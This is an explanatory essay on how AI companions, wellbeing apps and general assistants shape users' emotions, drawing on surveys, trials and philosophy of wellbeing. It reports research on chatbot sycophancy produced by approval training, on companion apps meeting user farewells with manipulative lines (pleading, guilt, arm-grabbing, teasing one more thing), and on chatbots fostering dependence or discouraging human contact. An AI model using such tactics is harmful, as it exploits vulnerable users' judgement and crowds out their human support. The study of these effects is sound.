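# Limits on AI systems that try to shape users' emotional and spiritual wellbeing

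## What are these systems, and what does it mean to shape someone's wellbeing?

People now talk to chatbots about grief, loneliness, quarrels and religious doubt. Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language, and most now run on a large language model, a network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next words. These conversations can leave a person calmer, angrier with a spouse, or surer of a belief. How far a chatbot should be allowed to go in changing what its user feels, wants and believes is partly a question for psychology and law, but also for philosophy, because any answer depends on what is good for a person and who gets to decide.

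Suppose a woman whose husband died two months ago writes to a chatbot about him every night. Much depends on which chatbot she uses.

### Four kinds of system

She might have an AI companion, a chatbot designed to keep up a personal relationship with her as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika, which the company Luka created in 2017, is one of the oldest and has more than 42 million users by the company's count. Luka says the app is meant to complement real-life relationships, not replace them. The widow is close to the user its makers first had in mind, because Replika began as a way to reconnect with a loved one who had died, hence the name, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

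A wellbeing system is an AI product whose stated purpose is to improve how its user feels or lives, such as a coaching or therapy app. Slingshot AI's Ash, for example, is for everyday troubles such as stress, grief and relationship conflict. A religious chatbot answers from a religious tradition or speaks as a religious figure. Magisterium AI draws on the documents of the Catholic Church, and a widow could ask it what the Church teaches about prayers for the dead. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built for many tasks, including practical ones such as helping with a tax return.

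These labels sort products by their makers' intentions, but people also use the products in other ways. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) defines an AI companion as an application that prompts people to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way, and adds that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can serve as companions too. ("Parasocial" describes a one-sided relationship.) The assistants have also become more like companions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a personal bond through, for example, simulated emotion, self-disclosure or signs of investment in the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

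### Where people go for comfort

Most emotional use happens on general-purpose assistants. The clearest evidence is a survey of 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census, that Kirk and colleagues conducted before a month-long trial. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Of everyone who reported any such use, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% a companionship product. People could choose more than one, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the same survey.

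Some American figures look lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), puts companionship at 4%. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", but it counts anyone who had used a language model for amusement, as two thirds of the group had. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with a chatbot, and 20% had turned to one when lonely. These shares equal about 9% and 5% of internet-using adults, close to Pew's figures for emotional support and companionship.

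In the Elon survey, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. This fits the British pattern but is weaker evidence for it, because the question covered use for any purpose, and someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes may confide elsewhere.

Counts of messages give much smaller numbers. In mid-2025, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, or about 47 million of the 2.5 billion sent each day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people ask what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of Claude conversations. That figure leaves out anyone who only wants to talk. A share of messages is also a poor guide to the share of people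 who use an assistant this way. If the widow sends an assistant spreadsheets all day and writes to it about her husband for ten minutes at night, the messages about him will be a small fraction of her total.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions and found several reasons people turn to an assistant rather than a purpose-built tool or a person. It is always available, they can stay anonymous, it doesn't judge them, and they don't have to burden a listener. The paper acknowledges that Reddit users are not a representative sample, but the reasons are plausible. For example, a widow may want to talk at two in the morning, when her sister is asleep.

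Price and habit also matter. After Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the UK in January 2026, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, asked 393 former users where they had turned for support. The main source was general-purpose AI for 27%, a private therapist for 8% and the National Health Service for 5%, while 26% had no support. Among those who had moved to a general assistant for mental health support, 78% gave instant access as a reason and 74% gave cost, but only 19% had found it more helpful than the alternatives. The percentages are rough because most of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI and only 5.3% of the people they invited replied. Still, they suggest that people use general assistants largely because they are readily available.

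### From ELIZA to training on approval

People can become attached to very simple programs. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words in what a person typed and turning the sentence into a question. His secretary became a famous early case of someone treating a chatbot as a confidant. She had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it, Weizenbaum wrote in his 1976 book, "she asked me to leave the room" (quoted in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025).

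ELIZA's manner came from rules that Weizenbaum wrote by hand, whereas a modern chatbot gets much of its manner from training on human approval. A model trained only to predict text will continue a passage but won't reliably answer a question, so developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then they have it generate two or more answers to the same message and ask a human rater which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%. The developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

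A chatbot might tell the widow that her husband would be proud of her and that it will be there every night for as long as she needs. Or it might say that tonight sounds hard and ask whether she ever rang her sister back. A rater who sees only one exchange may well prefer the first, warmer reply, and so may the widow. Their ratings don't show whether she is sleeping, working and seeing people six months later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues argue that approval collected after single conversations overstates how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour once they have lived with it.

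Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard methods treat a person's preferences as fixed in advance and independent of the system that is learning them. If months of nightly conversation change what the widow wants from company, then the system has partly caused her later approval, and a high score is no longer evidence that it has served the wishes she started with.

Training on approval is known to produce sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Using a Claude model as the grader, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The spirituality figure is hard to interpret because if the widow says that her husband is watching over her and the chatbot goes along with it, the chatbot could be flattering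 her or just being polite.

Developers also train on signals other than whether the user liked the answer. For relationship advice, Anthropic has the model write two replies to an invented scenario, and a separate copy of the model grades them against the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Ash's makers reward it for health outcomes and clinical appropriateness, sometimes alongside user satisfaction and sometimes in its place. These methods reward answers for being good for the user, so developers have to decide what is good for her.

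### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers have mostly given one of three answers, in a classification that Derek Parfit made standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. On that view, writing to the chatbot is good for the widow if it soothes her and has no painful consequences. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. Similarly, a chatbot that convinced the widow that her husband was really writing back might comfort her more than any honest one could. Hedonists can reply that this comfort would probably collapse and cause her pain. They can also question what people's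 refusal to plug in shows. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine, many chose to stay, so people may refuse to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they already have.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This account is the closest to how markets and approval training work, since it treats the widow's return to the chatbot each night as evidence that she benefits. Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a fierce craving for the next dose, with a free supply for life. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every morning, yet it is hard to believe that her life has improved. Psychologists similarly distinguish liking (the pleasure an experience gives) from wanting (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together,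 but one can occur without the other. In that case, the widow could develop emotional dependence, a reliance on the chatbot for comfort that she finds hard to give up and that crowds out other sources of support. Most desire theorists therefore count only the desires that she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly, or give most weight to her wishes about her life as a whole. This is a reasonable repair, but it means that her clicks and thumbs-up are no longer enough to show that she is better off.

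Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are on most lists. An evening with her sister might then do the widow more good than an evening with the chatbot, even if she prefers the chatbot and feels better after it. Peter Railton objected that something can hardly be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her even when she understands it fully. Another worry is who writes the list, since a company that trains a chatbot on its own list will be applying it to millions of strangers.

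Researchers on AI and wellbeing tend to work from a short list of what people need to do well. Huang and colleagues, for example, use self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people do well when they meet three needs: relatedness (closeness to others), competence (the ability to cope) and autonomy. They place looking for company under relatedness, advice on coping under competence, and moral and spiritual questions under autonomy.

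On an ordinary night, all three accounts of wellbeing imply that the widow needs sleep and someone to talk to. They differ on false comfort, craving, and slow withdrawal from other people, the cases that worry critics of AI companions.

### What "spiritual" adds

Spiritual wellbeing covers a person's sense that life has meaning, her connection to something beyond herself (God, the dead, nature, a moral order) and, for many people, religious practice. The Spiritual Well-Being Scale, a questionnaire that Raymond Paloutzian and Craig Ellison published in 1982, has ten items on the person's relationship with God and ten on purpose and satisfaction in life. Harold Koenig, a psychiatrist who studies religion and health, has objected that items on purpose and contentment measure good mental health rather than spirituality. If he is right, a chatbot could raise someone's "spiritual" score just by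 improving her mood.

Each of the three accounts can include the spiritual. A hedonist can count peace of mind, a desire theorist can count the wish to live faithfully, and John Finnis, a Catholic legal philosopher, put religion on his list of basic goods. But a believer may not accept her own state as the measure at all. She may think that mourning ought to hurt for a while, or that a falsehood about God is a loss even if it consoles her. Religious practice also has requirements that feelings can't satisfy. A Jewish mourner who wants to say Kaddish, the traditional prayer, needs ten adults present, and a chatbot doesn't count as one of them. Huang and colleagues classify spiritual questions under autonomy, which seems to me too narrow because it covers a person's private search but leaves out the congregation.

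### Answering, supporting and steering

Some nights the widow asks how long sleeplessness usually lasts after a death, or which poem would suit a memorial. She can judge the system's answer against what she wanted. On other nights she writes only that she misses him. She hasn't asked anything, so a good reply offers support by responding to what she said and helping her through the hour. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts ChatGPT messages along similar lines, into asking, doing (the user wants a task done) and expressing (the user shares views or feelings without seeking information or action).

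A scheme like that misses steering, which happens in the system's replies rather than the user's messages. A system steers the widow when its replies move her towards a state that its maker chose or its training rewarded, and that she did not ask for. The state might be acceptance of the death, an earlier bedtime, a religious conviction or a paid subscription. According to eSafety, a Replika character's mood depends partly on how often the user writes and on the gifts she buys it, which gives her a reason to write and to buy. In the Elon survey, 27% of users said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% that it at times discourages them from talking with other people. These are impressions, and the effect could arise without anyone at the company intending it, because training can favour replies that bring people back if those replies also win approval.

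Every reply steers, since even "have you told your sister?" pushes the widow in some direction, so the boundary between steering and support is a matter of degree. We can still ask whether she shares the aim, whether she can see it, and whether she can easily refuse. The answers matter for her autonomy, which is her capacity to form her own values and judgements and to act on them. If she signed up for a programme to improve her sleep, knew how it worked and could stop at any time, she has given informed consent to its nudges towards bed. Informed consent is the voluntary agreement of a competent person who understands what she is agreeing to and can withdraw.

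Suppose instead that she types goodnight and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her. That is manipulation, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. If the chatbot's maker owed her a duty of loyalty, the obligation many professionals have to put a client's interests before their own, the reply would breach that too. A kinder maker might decide that nightly conversations are bad for her and cut them off after twenty minutes without asking her. This is paternalism, interference with a person's choices for her own good and without her agreement, even though nobody has deceived her and she might well be better off. It is hardest to defend when the person is a competent adult, as she is.

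## How do conversations with an AI change what people feel and want?

The widow can't easily tell how her nightly conversations affect her. If she misses the chatbot more in March than in January, the chatbot may have caused the change, or she may just have had a lonely winter. An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a sizeable difference between them at the end comes from the chatbots.

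Kirk and colleagues ran a trial with 3,534 UK adults between April and June 2025 and published it that December. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single conversation with one and answered more questions a month later.

### Turning warmth up and down

The researchers wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while changing as little else about it as possible. They used a steering vector, which directly alters a model's internal calculations, because users can override written instructions. In one test, simulated users asked a chatbot midway through a conversation to change how it behaved. Relationship-seeking shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale in models given written instructions, and by less than a quarter of a point in models with the steering vector.

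A language model turns each word or piece of a word in a conversation into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and revises the list in each of dozens of layers. Partway through, a researcher can add a second list, called a steering vector. The next layer then receives h + λv instead of h, where h is the model's own list, v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is a number that sets the dose. For example, with the two-number lists h = (2, 5) and v = (1, −2), a dose of 0.5 gives (2.5, 4) and a dose of −1 gives (1, 7).

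To find v, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. A training program then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and the avoiding ones less probable, and subtracting it did the opposite. The program used the formula that reward models use, 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a is how much v raises the log-probability of the relationship-seeking reply and b is how much it raises that of the avoiding reply. The formula's value rises as a increases relative to b.

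Kirk and colleagues applied the vector at the 31st layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At positive values the model joked, described feelings and experiences as its own, and showed signs of investment in the user. At negative values it was formal and impersonal. Most of its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, but its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. This range is slightly wider than the one used in the trial. The warm models were therefore also more sycophantic, which may explain part of the results that follow.

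### Four weeks of weekday conversations

Each daily user had one version of the model throughout and talked to it for five to ten minutes at a time. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to have a model with or without a record of earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started reached the final session.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, a change that ratings from single conversations would miss. Ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking models (by 0.17 points per conversation) and rose slightly for the relationship-avoiding ones (by 0.19), so the rise accounts for about half of the narrowing.

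The table gives the effect of having a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one. The first seven rows are averages over the month.

| Outcome | Difference, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no detectable effect) |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
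| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Wish for AI company in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

These effects are causal because participants were randomly assigned to models. Most are small, and the largest are on what people thought the model was. A month of short conversations shifted these views, but most participants still thought of the model as more tool than friend and did not believe that AI is conscious.

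The researchers measured sadness at parting by asking people each Friday how they felt now that the week's conversations were over. It rose by 1.9 points a week on average, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model for good. It rose faster with warmer models, by about 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ, though this only just reached statistical significance. People's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. The wish for future AI company seems to depend on repeated conversations, because a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later. The researchers did not follow the daily users past the final session, so nobody knows whether their wish faded.

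Engagement, attachment and the wish for AI company peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people find a chatbot insincere when it gushes or claims to have lived through things. This makes the rise in relationship-seeking across 100 models more worrying. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as the trial's model at λ = 0.28, so the trend was towards the level with the strongest effect. However, another language model produced these scores by grading one reply to each of 100 prompts, and they don't measure how a product behaves over months.

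### Liking less, wanting more

Addiction research offers one way to read these results: a heavy gambler or drug user may want the next bet or dose more even as he likes it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split between wanting and liking in the daily users. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting by sadness at parting, then estimated each person's trend in both.

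Among the participants, 45% came to like and want the model more, 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% came to like it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. Warm models made this pattern more common, with about one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one. The figure was one extra case in 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

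This is weaker evidence of dependence than it sounds. The main classification uses the direction of each trend, not its size, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness are enough to qualify. People can also be sad at parting without craving more, as they often are at the end of a good holiday. These objections apply to both the warm and cold models, so the comparison between them still holds, but it shows a modest shift in a rough indicator.

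The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model for no extra pay. 44% of the daily users did so. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had talked to a model once, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the difference may have another cause. Overall, people did not say goodbye more often to warm models than to cold ones. They said goodbye surprisingly often even to the coldest model, and 16% of those who did felt worse about it afterwards.

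This attachment brought no measurable benefit to mental health or social ties. After four weeks, warm and cold models had the same effect on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties, and the trial was large enough to make a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. Warm models did leave people in a slightly better mood after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That may be because the political conversations did some good, since people who discussed personal matters fared no worse than those who had talked to a model only once. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that subject matter also affected emotional dependence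 in a 981-person trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

### Agreement and memory

The warm models were also more sycophantic, so the trial can't isolate the effect of agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement separately, using three versions of GPT-4o with the same tone. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. The study recruited 1,400 American adults, 1,364 of whom entered the analysis, and gave each person one of the three models or none. Those with a model had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

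People who used the agreeable model rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, small by the usual convention. Users of the agreeable model did not spend less time with others, but they became more willing to take their problems to the AI. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

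The most likely explanation is a contrast effect. People who used the neutral model felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points out of 7. With the agreeable model, that gap shrank to 0.13, and those for whom it shrank most tended to be less satisfied. If the widow feels that her chatbot understands her every mood at once, her sister may start to seem slow to understand. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in blame after a single conversation, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that an agreeable model turns users against their friends by taking their side in quarrels.

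The result on satisfaction needs some caution because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes. The comparison was also with a neutral AI, so it doesn't show that people with an agreeable chatbot are less content with their friends than people with no chatbot. The researchers found a related change after one conversation. Among 592 people, those who had talked to the agreeable model expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through. Both effects were small.

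People tend to choose the agreeable model anyway. When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to it. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

So far, most of the evidence suggests that people don't become more attached to a chatbot that remembers past conversations and could, for example, ask the widow how the anniversary went. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reported a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot with each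 session, and the increase was about the same in all three groups. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory made little difference to attachment, although people noticed it.

Memory affected how much people revealed about themselves. In the transcripts, the number of personal disclosures grew fastest in the group whose chatbot had memory, but those participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did.

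Akbulut and colleagues also asked how comfortable people were seeking advice from other humans. Comfort fell over the five days in the memory group and in the group without personalisation, but not in the questionnaire group. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused the fall; a week of dwelling on one's relationships might have. The questionnaire group's advantage over the group without personalisation is a causal effect, but it was clear only for asking experts and was not statistically significant for asking friends.

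### Keeping people from leaving

Companion apps can influence people at particular moments as well as through their general manner. The best-studied of these moments is the goodbye. Users often say they are leaving, much as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

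The researchers had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers judged the app's reply. On the five companion apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish from a public benefit corporation, produced none.

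An experiment then tested whether the tactics work. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and got one of six randomly assigned replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
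| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protesting that it is too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic. In 3.2% of manipulative replies the app ignored the farewell, which the experiment did not test.)

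The headline figure from this work, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×", comes from the messages people sent after the hint. The farewells did cause people to stay, but even the hint kept them for less than a minute and a half longer than a neutral goodbye. It worked by making them curious. The needier and more forceful lines drew annoyed replies more often than the hint did, though more of the replies to them were polite than annoyed. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving after a manipulative reply, and 43% answered politely. Guilt had no measurable effect, but these people had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and someone who has confided in it for a year may react differently.

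De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit farewells. Companies gain from longer sessions, but the study can't show that they designed the farewells to prolong them. The two most common tactics in the apps were the two least effective in the experiment, which would be odd if companies had tuned these lines to keep people talking. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, and a character that a user has written as a jealous lover will behave like one. A company is still responsible for what its product does, but a ban on deliberate manipulation might miss much of this behaviour.

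Some of the tactics annoy users, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. Another 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 74 after the grabbed arm, 70 after the plea, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at detecting this sort of manipulation. His own data suggest something slightly different, because readers rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But it didn't make them more likely to say they would quit, so companies have little commercial reason to drop the most effective tactic.

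### Romance, and the people it may displace

Participants in the trials mostly spent a few minutes a day with a chatbot they had not chosen. The evidence on longer and more intense attachments comes mainly from interviews. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI between ages 18 and 25. Some used companion apps, and others used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Several of the relationships had lasted more than a year.

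Many participants had been lonely or in conflict with their families when they started. Most felt the relationship had done them good, and they described more confidence, less anxiety and practice at talking about feelings. Some also described something close to emotional dependence. One woman went from two hours of conversation a day to chatting from morning until she fell asleep, and began skipping classes. Another compared staying away from her companion to drug use. Seven of the 16 had broken up with an AI, and five of those went back. Others stopped without much trouble once their exams were over or their social lives picked up.

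The companions' words sometimes encouraged this. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which seems to draw on the same interviews, describes a companion that constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. When another participant's parents would not support her going to a concert, her companion suggested they might not understand what it meant to her.

Participants described both good and bad effects on their human relationships. One said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in her boyfriend, and another found it harder to comfort people after months of having her own feelings validated. A third stopped joining calls with her friends while she was involved with her companion, but credited its pep talks with helping her make new friends at college.

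Interviews like these can show what an attachment feels like and suggest what to measure. They can't show how common these experiences are, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online communities devoted to AI companions. They also can't show that the AI caused the changes, and Chen and Hiniker warn against reading the reported impacts as causal effects. Someone may turn to a chatbot because she is already drifting away from her boyfriend, and people looking back on a relationship tend to make its story neater than it was.

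The trials have not found the displacement of human contact that some participants describe. Ibrahim and colleagues saw no drop in time spent with other people over three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for anyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who talk to one all day for months, because none of these trials required that.

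## Are people better off for it?

Heartbreak usually fades, so people who use a chatbot after a breakup would probably feel better in a month anyway. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about their breakup. A month later, users' distress scores had fallen by 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 in the control group. The chatbot accounts for the 2.58-point difference, about a quarter of the users' improvement.

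To compare studies that use different questionnaires, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing a difference like this by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. The standard deviation here was about 9.8 points, so the effect size was 2.58/9.8, or 0.26. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If improvements follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 means a random person from the chatbot group would have improved more than a random person from the control group about 57% of the time.

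Researchers can't do this subtraction without a control group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Ash for four weeks without one. People who used the app on more days and for more minutes were functioning better at the end, even after accounting for how well they were functioning at the start. But each measure of use explained at most about 2% of the variation, and people who are recovering may find it easier to keep using the app. Three of the four authors list Slingshot AI, Ash's maker, as an affiliation.

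The conclusions a trial can support depend on what its control group does. The easiest option is to put the group's members on a waiting list, where they get no attention, no new routine and no reason to expect improvement. Such a trial can show that an app works better than nothing, but not why. Members of an active control group do something comparable, such as keeping a journal or talking to a different chatbot. If the app's users still improve more, something particular to the app is probably helping them.

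### Wellbeing systems

The best-known trial of an AI therapist is *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau. It tested Therabot, which their laboratory at Dartmouth trained on dialogues written in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy. This therapy teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that go with them. The trial recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 had Therabot for four weeks of daily prompts and could keep using it for another four, while the other 104 were on a waiting list.

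Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about eating, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages include any improvement that would have happened anyway, but users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks, which suggests that a good part of the benefit came from having Therabot. During the trial, staff supervised the chatbot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting 13 inappropriate replies. The researchers warn against leaving a chatbot unsupervised with people in crisis. Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson, who led the trial, co-founded the company Therabot Labs to bring Therabot to the public.

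Flourish, a wellbeing app for people who aren't necessarily ill, has weaker but favourable results. Its chatbot asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to the app or a waiting list for six weeks. By the end, app users reported more positive feelings than the control group (effect size 0.33), and their loneliness had fallen faster. Their sense of flourishing held steady, while the control group's fell slightly. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

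Most of these gains only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested more than a dozen outcomes, so one or two may be due to chance. Two of the six authors work for the app's maker and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it. He also led the study of farewells in which Flourish was the only app that produced no manipulative replies. The other three authors, who declared no conflicts, led recruitment and data collection, and the team registered the trial in advance. These steps reduce the risk of bias, but an independent trial is still needed.

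Meta-analyses, which pool many trials, mostly find a small to medium benefit for depression but disagree about anxiety. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered chatbots that compose their own replies. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covered cognitive behavioural therapy chatbots. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) covered AI chatbots for depression.

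| Meta-analysis | Trials | Benefit for depression | Benefit for anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 0.49 | 0.43 (not significant) |
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10 for depression, 8 for anxiety | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 11 | 0.46 (range includes no effect) | – |

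The effects vary widely around these averages. Zhang and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.30 across all the symptoms they examined, but they estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.85, a large harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. They judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low.

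Trials with active control groups don't clearly find smaller benefits than other trials, as they should if waiting lists were inflating the results. For depression, Gong and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 in trials with active controls and 0.49 in the rest. For anxiety, the effects were 0.18 and 0.28. Neither difference was significant, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference either. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. However, both teams counted ordinary care as an active control, and ordinary care doesn't give people a new app to raise their hopes.

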